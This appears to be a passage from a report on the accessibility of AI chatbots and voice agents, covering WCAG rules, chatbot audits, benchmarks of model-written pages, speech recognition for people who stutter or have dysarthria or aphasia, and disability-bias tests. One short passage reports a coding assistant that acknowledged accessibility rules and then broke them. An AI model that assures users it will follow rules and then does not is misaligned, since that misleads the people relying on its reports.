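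A floating chat window can trap a customer's keyboard focus or cover parts of the page. Developers sometimes keep focus inside an open window deliberately, which is fine if the Escape key or a close button lets the customer out. Under WCAG, a window the customer can't leave makes the whole page fail, even if they never needed the chat. A window that covers the page is harder to judge. It fails criterion 2.4.11 only if it hides the focused control completely, and generally not if the customer opened it and can easily dismiss it. That exception doesn't apply to a chat window that opens by itself over the payment button.

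The rule on time limits matters most to people who write slowly. With some exceptions, such as limits that are essential to the activity, a service must let users turn the limit off, make it much longer, or extend it with a simple action after a warning at least 20 seconds before time runs out. In 20 seconds, someone who types two words a minute on a communication device can press a key to stay connected but cannot type a reply.

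WCAG criterion 3.2.6, Consistent Help, covers contact details, ways to reach a person and fully automated contact, such as a chatbot. If a site repeats one of these on several pages, it must appear in the same relative place each time, but the criterion does not require that the help works.

### The audit of 106 chatbots

The largest audit of chat interfaces is Rajmohan, Desai and Das's *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (2025). They collected 322 chatbots from academic papers, directories and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking". After removing those that worked only on mobile devices or not at all, they had 106. They ran four tools on each: Google's Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights, the SiteImprove Accessibility Checker, and Microsoft's Accessibility Insights, which guides a person through manual checks. They checked ambiguous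 or incomplete automated results by hand.

The study's main finding is that over 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility issue. The average accessibility score was 87.4 out of 100 on Lighthouse and 87.8 on PageSpeed Insights.

Those results can both be true, because a page can score well on Lighthouse's accessibility checks and still have serious barriers. The score is a weighted average of checks that a page passes or fails. If the checks relevant to a page have a total weight of 100, and the one for unnamed buttons has a weight of 10, a page whose only fault is an unnamed send button scores 90. Keyboard traps don't affect the score, because Lighthouse lists them among the things to check by hand. A chat window that keyboard users can't leave could therefore score 100. The median web page scored over 85 in 2025, according to the Web Almanac, so by this measure the chatbots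 were about as accessible as a typical page.

The 80% figure is less well supported. It appears in the paper's abstract and conclusion, but the results section gives no count to support it. That section ranks ten chatbots by the severity of their problems and identifies only two, ChainGPT and TaxBot, as having critical violations that could completely block some users. This is hard to reconcile with critical issues in more than 80 of the 106 chatbots. According to the abstract, 45% of chatbots also had missing structure or misused ARIA, the code that describes interactive elements to assistive technology, but according to the results, almost 45% of the *issues* were of this kind. These claims differ because a few very inaccessible chatbots could account for most of the issues.

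Rajmohan and colleagues also report that accessibility scores from Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights correlate strongly, at r = 0.861, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They take this to mean that the two tools consistently capture the same problems. But PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse on Google's computers, and Lighthouse uses axe-core for its accessibility checks. The correlation therefore compares two runs of the same test, perhaps at different screen sizes or on different versions of the page, and doesn't show that the scores are right. If anything, 0.861 is lower than one would hope, since one run accounts for only about three-quarters of the variation in the other.

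Accessibility Insights also uses axe-core for its automated checks. Of the four tools, only SiteImprove provides a second set of automated checks, and the paper gives no correlation for it. The study's "multi-tool approach" is therefore less varied than it seems.

It is also unclear what the scores measured. The sample mixed full-page chatbots with widgets embedded in other sites, and the researchers ran Lighthouse on each chatbot's public web address. When a widget is closed, the Lighthouse report mostly covers the surrounding page, and the scan may not reach inside a frame that another company supplies. The sample also included products such as Tabnine, a programming assistant, so it does not represent the chatbots that banks and utilities give their customers.

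The study found keyboard traps, missing focus indicators and inaccessible pop-up windows, so it is still useful evidence that deployed chatbots have the faults in the table above. Finding out how many have them would require testing a clearly defined group of customer-facing assistants by hand.

### Web pages that models write

Language models now write much of the code for websites, and a developer who asks one for a chat window will get whatever accessibility faults it tends to produce. The Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation, with the software company ServiceNow, launched the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) in May 2025 to measure those tendencies.

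AIMAC prompts each model to build a web page in each of 28 categories, such as sports or business, without mentioning accessibility. It opens the pages in a real browser and uses axe-core to count violations of WCAG 2.2 at level AA. Each prompt includes examples picked at random from a larger pool, so that companies can't train their models on the exact wording.

The score, which AIMAC calls debt, is lower for better pages. For each type of fault on a page, the formula is

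weight × (1 + k × log₂ N)

where N is the number of times the fault occurs. The weight is 5 for critical faults, such as an empty button, and 2 for serious ones, such as low contrast. The value of k is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.5 for serious ones and 0.33 for contrast. The logarithm stops one bad colour choice from dominating the result. One nameless button scores 5, while a hundred pieces of faint text score about 6.4 in total. A model's overall debt is its median across the 28 pages.

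The newest ranking, from January 2026, covers 37 models that newer releases have since overtaken. GPT 5.2 Pro came first with a debt score of 2.77, followed by GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.2 at 3.05. A page scores 3.05 if its only detected fault is three pieces of faint text. Claude Opus 4.5 came 25th at 7.06. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last at 10.65, with 47 nameless links and 29 unlabelled form controls across its pages, faults that Google's Lighthouse tool could have detected.

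AIMAC found that the top two and bottom four places were stable under different scoring choices, while places 6 to 16 were less stable. Low contrast made up 82.8% of violations, so the ranking depends heavily on how models choose colours. Because the ranking uses the median, a model could produce several unusable pages and still rank well. AIMAC acknowledges that the scan does not cover keyboard use or how a page flows in a screen reader, so a chat window could have a debt of zero and still trap keyboard users.

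AIMAC's comparison of model-written business pages with real business websites is best ignored, because the two counts come from different scanners that define and count problems differently. AIMAC reports 10.7 detected problems per page for the models against 44.8 for the real websites (76.2% fewer), but the second number comes from a scanner called WAVE. The actual gap could be much larger or smaller.

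Intopia (2026), an accessibility consultancy, tests newer models by having them write simple interface components. Its benchmark, updated on 3 December, combines automated scans and browser tests with judgments by an AI model and a light human review. Without accessibility guidance, Claude Fable 5.2 met 98.8% of the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol 95.9% and GPT-6 Luna 88.5%. With Intopia's own accessibility instructions loaded, the first two reached 100% and Luna 99%. No model failed any criteria for labels and messages. On keyboard use, Luna failed 35 of 384 criteria and Fable 5.2 failed six.

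These are excellent results, but small failure rates add up. If a chat window had to meet 100 such criteria, each with an independent 1.2% chance of failing, it would have about a 70% chance of failing at least one. Intopia makes a similar point, and adds that these are only its simplest tests and that WCAG applies to whole pages.

AI coding tools still have trouble making whole sites accessible. KESQ's *Study* (2026) describes a test by AudioEye, which sells accessibility software. AudioEye gave coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable the same brief for a news site, an online shop and a financial services site, and asked for WCAG compliance. None of the five met basic accessibility standards. AudioEye benefits from that conclusion, but it is plausible, because many problems on real sites come from how components interact. For example, a chat window and a cookie notice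 may each work alone but fail when both are open.

Asking for accessibility does not guarantee it. *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?* (Steenhout, 2026) describes giving a coding assistant explicit accessibility rules, which it acknowledged, explained and then broke. Getting an acceptable result sometimes took eight or nine rounds of corrections. Steenhout openly opposes generative AI, and this is one person's experience over several months with an unnamed tool. Still, the practical lesson for a bank is to test the page itself rather than rely on the assistant's assurance that it will follow the rules, as an auditor would advise anyway.

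### Tables, symbols and formulas in a reply

Auditing an empty chat window can miss accessibility barriers in the formatting of the chatbot's replies, which are generated only when a customer sends a message. On a conventional page, the text is already written when the auditor examines it.

Most language models format their answers in Markdown, which uses asterisks to mark bold text and vertical bars to separate table columns. The chat window has to convert this into HTML. If it doesn't, a screen reader may read out the asterisks, which is why one of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed asks assistants to leave them out. If it converts badly, the reply can look correct but have no structure. The failure Steenhout describes was in this kind of conversion. The coding assistant replaced headings and lists with generic containers, so sighted readers would see a list but screen reader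 users would hear undifferentiated text. WCAG's criterion 1.3.1, Info and Relationships, covers this.

A table's accessibility depends heavily on the conversion. Suppose a customer asks a bank to compare the overdraft rates and monthly fees of three accounts. In a properly built table, a screen reader user can move from cell to cell and hear which account and charge each figure belongs to. Without header cells, they may hear "39.9%, £5, 35%, £0" and have to remember the layout. Even a good table is harder to follow when it arrives in a live region, because screen readers generally announce new messages as plain text. The customer hears the numbers in one stream and then has to go back and find the table to make sense of them. With only three accounts, a sentence about each would be better.

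Depending on the product and its settings, a screen reader may speak a punctuation mark, pause at it or skip it. AIMAC found between 0 and 764 em dashes per model on its generated pages, but the screen reader users it consulted did not consider them a practical problem. Skipping a minus sign is much more serious, because a customer who is £40 overdrawn may hear that they have £40. The assistant can avoid this by writing "overdrawn by £40". Screen readers read emoji by name, so three party popper emoji at the end of a message can be heard as "party popper" three times.

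Formulas are rare in customer service, but a customer might ask how a lender calculated the interest on a loan. A model may write the formula in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. If the chat window can't convert LaTeX, it will show the source code, which a screen reader reads as a jumble of backslashes and brackets. If the window flattens the formula into ordinary text, 1.02 to the power of 12 can turn into 1.0212. If it produces a picture with no description, a screen reader user can't read the formula, and the window fails criterion 1.1.1, Non-text Content. The best option is MathML, a markup language that lets compatible screen readers speak a formula correctly and move through its parts.

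Because both the chat window and the model contribute to these faults, an auditor has to check the model's raw output and how the window renders it. The auditor also needs to ask questions that will produce a table, a list, a link and a calculation, since a scan of the opening greeting would find none of these faults.

### Language models as auditors

Manual checks are slow and expensive, and many involve understanding language, such as judging whether a description fits its picture or whether a link's text explains where it leads. Language models are therefore an obvious candidate for them.

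Early results from using language models to find accessibility problems were encouraging. van de Hoef and colleagues cite a 2025 study by López-Gil and Pereira in which a language model detected 87.2% of problems across test cases for three criteria that normally need a person to check. They also cite a comparison by Hinderks and others in which GPT-4o, given tailored prompts, found 88% of the violations planted in web content, while Lighthouse found 24%.

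Van de Hoef and colleagues built a browser extension that sends a page's code and text to a locally hosted version of Microsoft's Copilot, with a separate prompt for each WCAG criterion. Each prompt described the guideline, the common failures and the conditions for passing. The researchers ran the extension on two pages of their university's website that human experts had already audited in full, and compared the findings.

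| Measure | Page 1 | Page 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code correctly located | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Correct WCAG criterion assigned | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Precision (share of the model's findings that were right) | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Recall (share of the experts' findings that the model also made) | 8.0% | 17.9% |

The model often pointed to the right part of the page, but usually gave the wrong reason. A person would have to read about 22 findings on the first page, or 42 on the second, to reach one that was correct. The model fully justified 89 findings on the second page, but most of them concerned the same "favourite" button with a missing attribute. It suggested only one fully correct repair on each page.

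The scoring may have been harsh, because some of the model's "false" findings could have been real faults that the experts had missed or that had appeared since their audit. It may also have been lenient, because the researchers included only criteria on which the experts had found at least one problem. False alarms about the other criteria did not count against the model, though a real auditor would have to read those too.

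Two pages and one Copilot installation, which the researchers prompted but did not train for the task, are not enough to judge the strongest models of late 2026, which would very likely score higher. The gap between 88% on planted faults and single-digit precision on real pages is still a useful warning, because planted faults are usually clear-cut and isolated, while a real page has hundreds of elements that could plausibly be wrong. A company that wants a model to audit pages should first test it on pages that experts have recently audited, and count its false alarms as well as the real faults it finds.

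For now, van de Hoef and colleagues recommend using their tool to decide where a human auditor should look first. That could save a good deal of time on a large site, but it would help less with a chat window, where the worst faults appear only when someone presses a key or waits for a reply. The extension read code and text, so it could not have detected focus jumping away after a message. A model that operates a browser could press Tab, send a message and check where focus landed, and an auditor could confirm each result in seconds.

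## How well voice assistants understand atypical speech

A phone voice agent has no windows or buttons for an auditor to check. Customers depend on it to recognise what they say and let them finish. Both are harder when speech is atypical, meaning it differs a lot from the speech most recognisers were trained on. Callers may speak atypically because they stutter, slur their words due to Parkinson's disease, struggle to find words after a stroke, or have been deaf since childhood.

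### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong. They compare its output with a correct transcript and calculate

(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

Suppose a customer says, "Please cancel the card payment I made on Monday morning." A recogniser that substitutes one of these ten words and drops another has an error rate of 20%. If it produces "Please cancel that card payment I made Monday morning", the request is still clear. If it produces "Please cancel the card I made on Sunday morning", the error rate is the same, but the bank might cancel the card and let the payment go through.

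A transcript with a higher word error rate can be the better one. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asked "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", with an error rate of 20%, and another produced "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% but keeps the meaning. The competition therefore also scored how well each transcript preserved the speaker's meaning. Across 29 leading entries, those with lower error rates generally preserved meaning better (correlation −0.96). Word error rate is therefore a good way to rank recognisers but a poor way to judge whether one customer's request was transcribed with its meaning intact.

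A recogniser's error rate also depends on what counts as the correct transcript. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 recognisers on recordings of people who stutter, scoring each against what the speaker literally said ("I I want to uhmm go") and what the speaker meant ("I want to go"). The recogniser that came first on the literal transcripts came fifth on the intended ones. A speech therapist may need the literal version, but a bank needs the intended one and should ask which version its supplier used to measure errors.

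For comparison, the best recognisers get about 4.4% of words wrong on a standard mix of typical speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The error rate is about 2% for people reading aloud and 5 to 12% for spontaneous speech.

### Taking a pause for the end of a turn

A voice assistant can recognise every word correctly and still fail the user by interrupting before they finish. *FireRedChat* (2025) points out that in a text chat, the user presses "send" to show that a message is finished. A voice assistant has to work this out from the sound.

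The simplest way for an agent to decide that a caller has finished speaking is to wait for a set period of silence, which is 500 milliseconds by default in one of OpenAI's interfaces for voice agents. With this method, if a caller says "I want to dispute a" and then gets stuck on the next word for a second, the agent treats the turn as over. A newer method, semantic turn detection, also considers what the person has said so far, and waits longer if they seem to be in the middle of a thought.

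A voice assistant that waits longer before replying interrupts less but responds more slowly. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish conversation, found that an agent relying on silence alone would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of the speakers' pauses. Using the words as well shortened the wait by less than a tenth of a second. *TurnBench* (2026) found a bigger benefit from using language, since OpenAI's silence-based detector exceeded the limit on false alarms and the detectors that took language into account stayed within it.

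Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, tested how real-time voice systems respond when someone pauses and then carries on, using pauses from unscripted conversations between people. OpenAI's GPT Realtime started talking during 26% of the pauses when its silence setting was 300 milliseconds, and during 17% at 500 milliseconds. With semantic turn detection on its most patient setting, the figure fell to 6%, but its replies began a median of six seconds after the speaker had resumed. The commercial systems almost always replied, and often missed the pause only because they were so slow that the person had already started talking again.

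Connection delay can hide a newer model's tendency to interrupt users when they pause. In *InteractionBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Live appeared to wait through 23 of 30 mid-turn pauses when measured at the listener's end of the connection, which added about 1.5 seconds of delay. By the server's clock, the model spoke during 28 of the 30. A faster connection could therefore make it interrupt more, and a company that tests over one connection may see different behavior than its customers do.

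Bastani and Modarressi chose lively conversations, so slow speakers are probably rare in their sample. The best measurements for people who stutter are older. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study by Apple, recorded people giving commands to a voice assistant. The company had set its end-of-turn detector to cut off about 3% of requests from the general population. The detector cut off an average of 23.8% of requests from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, and more than half of the requests from seven of them. Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold to suit people who stutter:

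| Speakers used to set the threshold | Requests cut off | Median wait after the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

A phone call has many turns, so these differences add up. If each turn independently had a 23.8% chance of being cut off, a caller would have an 89% chance of at least one interruption in an eight-turn call. At 2.5%, the chance would be 18%. Real interruptions are less evenly spread, and a few callers would face one at almost every turn.

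The study is also good evidence that interruption and misrecognition are separate faults. Requests with more blocks (silent or gasping stops when no word comes out) were more likely to get cut off, but blocks had no significant relationship with word errors. Repeated parts of words ("be-be-become") were very strongly related to word errors, because the recogniser transcribed the extra syllables as extra words. A more accurate recogniser won't help a caller who blocks if the agent starts answering before they finish.

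People with conditions other than stuttering may also need more time to speak. Research cited in *You have interrupted me again!*, a paper on voice assistants and dementia, found that people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder speak more slowly and are silent for longer. People with aphasia also pause a lot. Semantic detection might not suit them, because a detector that expects complete sentences can treat a finished request as unfinished when the speaker leaves out words.

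An operator can change how long the agent waits during a pause, the confidence it needs to treat the turn as over, and how long it waits for a caller who hasn't started speaking before it repeats itself or hangs up. A three-second wait would annoy many callers, so it is probably best to let each caller choose. Phones already let people hold down a button while they talk to a voice assistant, so it doesn't have to detect when they have finished. A phone agent could similarly ask callers to press a key when they finish, though this wouldn't work for someone who can't easily press keys.

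### People who stutter

In a test by Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate, 13.85%, measured against the words people intended to say. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 came second at 16.13%, and eight of the other nine recognisers were above 25%. The test used open models with default settings, and it doesn't show how well the leading commercial recognisers would do.

Some of the errors would be hard for an assistant to recover from. "For as long as I was in the workforce" became "for long-standing the workforce", and "I had therapy" became "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". Harmless differences, such as writing "20" for "twenty", also counted as errors.

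Error rates are much higher for people with more severe speech differences. In the Apple study, whose recordings date from 2020 and 2021, people with a mild stutter had an average error rate of 4.8%, about the same as typical speakers, while those with a severe stutter averaged 49.2%. But the assistant chose the wrong action for only 18.4% of the severe group's requests, because a few correct words are often enough to identify a simple command. Disputing a payment leaves less room for error, because the assistant also has to get the amount, date and shop's name right.

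The company could have fixed much of this without a new model. Lea and colleagues adjusted how the existing recogniser chose between candidate words and removed repeated words from its output. This cut the error rate for the 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter from 25.4% to 9.9%.

Few researchers have worked on how well voice assistants understand atypical speech. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, reviewed 228 papers on stuttering and speech technology. Of these, 170 were about detecting or classifying stutters, which is useful to therapists but does little for someone who stutters and is trying to phone a bank. Fewer than one in five reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists.

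### People with dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or imprecise speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles. The largest collection of such speech is the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with the help of patient organisations. In its 2025 challenge, teams trained speech recognisers on recordings from some participants and tested them on recordings from others. The full set of recordings covered 524 people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke.

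The winning team had an error rate of 8.11%, against 17.82% for an unmodified Whisper large-v2. The leading teams started with a publicly available recogniser and trained it further on the project's recordings, which suggests that a lack of suitable training data was a large part of the problem. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse than large-v2, with an error rate of 22.81%, which should worry companies that update their software automatically.

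*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 more recent systems on recordings from the same project. Without extra training, the best system got 13.4% of words wrong. Training one of the systems, Voxtral, on the project's recordings cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data.

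They also tried telling ten models the speaker's diagnosis and its effects on speech. This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse, apart from one that had not been transcribing properly without instructions. In further tests on two models, describing the wrong person's speech did no more harm than describing the speaker's own. A bank that knows a customer has dysarthria shouldn't expect a note in the agent's instructions to improve recognition. It would do better to use the note to have the agent offer a text option.

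With an error rate of 13.4%, a recogniser would get a 16-digit card number entirely right about one time in ten, if errors were independent and equally likely on every word. Digits are probably easier to recognise than most words. A service can avoid the problem for callers who can use a keypad by letting them type the number.

These averages also obscure the results for people with the greatest difficulty. Parkinson's disease accounted for about three-quarters of the challenge's recordings, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that most of the rated speech was at the most intelligible level. Both studies also capped each recording's error rate at 100% and used whichever of two correct transcripts gave the better score, which makes the recognisers look slightly more accurate than they are.

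In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. Their paper, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), grouped the speakers by the severity of their dysarthria.

| Severity | Speakers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
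|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With only eight speakers, the exact figures mean little. Averaged over all the services, one speaker with severe dysarthria had an error rate of 49.3% and another 77.5%. Newer models have also replaced several of the ones tested. But the gap between mild and severe dysarthria is so large that a company can't use an average for all speakers with dysarthria to predict whether a service will understand a particular customer.

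Alsayegh and Masood left out recordings of fewer than three words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". That was reasonable for a study of connected speech, but phone systems prompt callers for these short answers. The speakers also wore head-mounted microphones, which give a cleaner signal than a phone line.

One way to help people with severe dysarthria is to train a recogniser on their own voice. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), researchers trained Whisper large-v3 on 765 sentences recorded by one man, Paulo. Its error rate on 100 new sentences fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Paulo can use the trained model on his own computer, but a bank's phone line will still use its standard recogniser. He would need software to turn his speech into text or a clear synthetic voice before it reached the bank.

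Passing the call to a person doesn't always help either. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker whom eight unfamiliar listeners could not understand from audio alone. Their transcripts contained more character errors than there were characters to transcribe. Four of the people who assist him did better but still made many mistakes. A customer like him needs a way to get help that doesn't depend on his voice.

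Customers may also put in extra effort that error rates don't measure. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* (Mills, Duffy and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on dysarthria, found that poor recognition often prompts people to change how they speak. *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* reports that people with Parkinson's may also blame themselves for the device's mistakes, much as the blind customers in Istanbul did for the chatbots' failures.

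### People with aphasia, and words nobody said

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find words or build sentences. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers of four speech recognisers. The best had a median error rate of about 21%, and all four left out too many verbs. In a request to a bank, the verb often shows whether the customer wants to make a payment or cancel one.

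Some of the difficulty comes from the kind of speech that researchers record. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for the comparison group, so roughly two-thirds of the error rate for people with aphasia might be unrelated to their aphasia.

Speech recognisers can also transcribe words that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used in aphasia research. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. They were more common when the speaker paused for longer, and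 people with aphasia tend to pause more.

Although the 1% rate for invented sentences is small beside an error rate of 21%, an invented sentence is worse than a misheard word because it can look sensible. An agent that received one would answer a request the customer never made. The risk comes from silence, so the same long pause could lead one agent to interrupt the customer and another to act on invented words.

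These hallucinations may be quite fixable. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful invented text on the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found it. It repeated words in a loop on ten of them, and its developers removed the repetitions by deleting words too short to be real. The problem remains in unmodified Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. These results cover only one recogniser, and they don't show how often speech-to-speech models, which answer from the audio without a separate transcript, respond to words nobody said.

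### Deaf speakers

The evidence is thinnest for deaf people who speak. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) concludes from earlier research that speech recognisers consistently do worse on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, mainly because developers train them on fluent speech from non-disabled people. The five conditions in the Speech Accessibility Project's challenge did not include deafness, so the progress made there may not carry over to deaf speakers.

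*Automating Speech Audiometry in Quiet and in Noise* describes a speech recogniser that scores hearing tests by listening to patients repeat words. It matched human experts, but the researchers tested few people with severe hearing loss and nobody with a cochlear implant, and they warn that its accuracy could be poor for both groups. No recent trial seems to give an error rate for deaf speakers on the recognisers companies now use. Even with perfect recognition, a deaf caller would still need the agent's answers as text, which a voice line can't provide without captions or a relay service.

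### Tests of complete voice agents

A recogniser's errors matter only if they stop callers getting what they want. An agent that transcribes "Monday" as "Sunday" can read the date back and let the caller correct it. Finding out whether this happens requires testing the whole agent.

Several benchmarks now measure how well voice agents complete tasks for callers with typical speech. In *τ-Voice* (2026), simulated customers phoned agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The xAI agent did best, completing 51% of tasks with clean audio and 38% in realistic conditions, though it also interrupted the most. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested more systems later in the year, and they completed between 17% and 45% of its harder calls. Completion across all the systems fell from 39% with clean audio to 9% with a television on in the background. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller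 and answered it. They might also mistake a carer for the caller when the carer helps the caller find a word.

*τ-Voice* mentions that people with speech impediments may get worse service, but it varied only noise, accents and the timing of turns. *VAmoS Part Deux* included angry callers. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) came closer to testing atypical speech by using recordings of real people speaking disfluently, but it sorted its scenarios by the number of steps in a task rather than by how disfluent the speaker was.

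There seems to be no published test in which people who stutter, or who have dysarthria or aphasia, called a complete voice agent to get something done. The same seems true of relay calls and the synthetic voices of communication devices. So it is unknown how many of these callers would finish a task, even when the error rate of the agent's speech recogniser is known. An agent that checks what it heard could serve them better than one that doesn't, even if its recogniser is much less accurate. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) notes that existing tests of whether an agent asks for clarification don't check whether the correction leads to a completed task.

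Speech recognition probably works well on relay calls when the operator speaks for the customer, because the operator is trained and speaks clearly. The greater risk is that an agent might talk over the operator or end the call during the long silences while people type.

Many voice benchmarks use synthetic voices for their simulated callers, so agents have already been tested on artificial speech like that of communication devices, although at a normal speaking pace. At typical composing speeds, a person using one of these devices needs 33 to 50 seconds to prepare a ten-word answer. The device would then say the whole sentence fluently, so the agent might correctly detect when the answer ends, but a limit on how long it waits for the answer to begin could end the call. *It's Complicated* suggests measuring the accuracy of the text and how often people who use these devices succeed in taking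 a turn at all. A company could measure turn-taking from its call recordings by counting how often the agent speaks again before the customer has answered.

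## Benchmarks that compare answers with and without a disability mentioned

An assistant that recognises every word can still give a disabled customer a worse answer than it gives other customers. Researchers look for this with pairs of test cases that differ only in that one includes an access need or mentions a disability. The method follows from a definition of disability bias as treating a person with a disability less favourably than someone without one in the same or similar circumstances. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models portray disabled people, takes this definition from earlier research.

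Early paired tests changed a few words in a sentence. Older language models tended to rate a sentence as more negative or toxic when it contained words related to disability. Newer tests compare whole answers.

### How AccessEval works

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) had GPT-4o invent people who might ask about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media or technology, and then write their questions. They removed overlapping questions and neutral ones that already touched on disability, which left 234. Each neutral question has nine other versions, making 2,106 pairs, with one version for each category of disability: vision, hearing, speech, mobility, neurological, genetic and developmental, learning, sensory and cognitive, and mental health. In finance, for example, one version of "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" adds "as a person with speech impairments".

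Twenty-one models answered every question, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many small open models. Newer models have superseded all of them. Panda and colleagues scored each answer in three ways:

- VADER, a sentiment tool, rates how positive or negative the wording is from a fixed list of words.
- Regard, a classifier, estimates how favourably the text presents the people it describes.
- A model judge, meaning a language model used to score another model's answers, gave a mark out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B.

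The headline figure for each measure is the share of pairs in which the disability version did worse:

Δ = (1/N) × Σ 1[Qᵢ − Dᵢ ≥ 0.05 × Qᵢ]

Here N is the number of pairs, Qᵢ is the score of the neutral answer in pair i, and Dᵢ is the score of the disability answer. The bracket equals 1 if the disability answer scored at least 5% lower and 0 otherwise. In one published example, the judge gave 8 to an answer about the best credit cards, 6 to each of the versions for people with visual and hearing impairments, and 5 to the version for people with mental health disorders, so all three pairs count as worse.

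The judge scored 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers lower when the question mentioned a disability, and 49% of GPT-4o's. Across all 21 models, the share of lower-scored answers was highest for questions that mentioned a speech impairment (48%) and lowest for sensory and cognitive conditions (36%). By subject, it was highest for technology (48%) and lowest for education (34%).

### How often an answer would score worse by chance

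A rate near 50% is roughly what this formula would produce if mentioning a disability made no difference. If both scores were random draws from the same distribution, the disability answer would score lower in about half the pairs, or slightly fewer once the 5% margin is applied. The models' rates ranged from 47% to 61% on Regard and from 50% to 62% on VADER. Most are a little above half, so there may be a small real effect. Even at a rate of 57%, though, up to 43% of answers could score better when a disability is mentioned.

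The obvious check is the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% better, but Panda and colleagues do not report it for any model or measure. They also did not ask each neutral question twice, which would have shown how often the second answer scored worse than the first by chance.

The judge's scores are harder to interpret because many pairs probably tie, which would put the chance rate below half by an unknown amount. The paper's paired t-tests help because they test whether the average difference within pairs is larger than chance would explain, with answers that improved offsetting answers that got worse. On the judge's scores, the neutral answers averaged higher for all 21 models, and every difference was statistically significant.

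With 2,106 pairs, though, a tiny difference can be significant. Dividing each t-statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives the average drop in standard deviations, which shows how large it was:

| Model | Disability answers judged worse | Average drop, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 23% | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 0.74 |
| Cohere Command A | 54% | 0.96 |

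Almost a quarter of Phi-3.5-mini's answers were worse when a disability was mentioned, but its average barely changed, so the answers that improved must have nearly offset the declines. A rate of about 23% therefore seems close to what the judge measure produces when there is hardly any difference. Claude's 29% is not far above that rate, while GPT-4o's 49% is much harder to explain by chance.

The t-tests also overstate how certain the results are, because the pairs are not independent. Each neutral answer appears in nine pairs, so a neutral answer that happens to score high makes nine disability answers look worse. In the most extreme case, this would cut every t-statistic to a third of its value. Claude's would fall from 7.5 to 2.5 and remain significant, but Phi-3.5-mini's would fall from 2.4 to 0.8 and no longer be significant.

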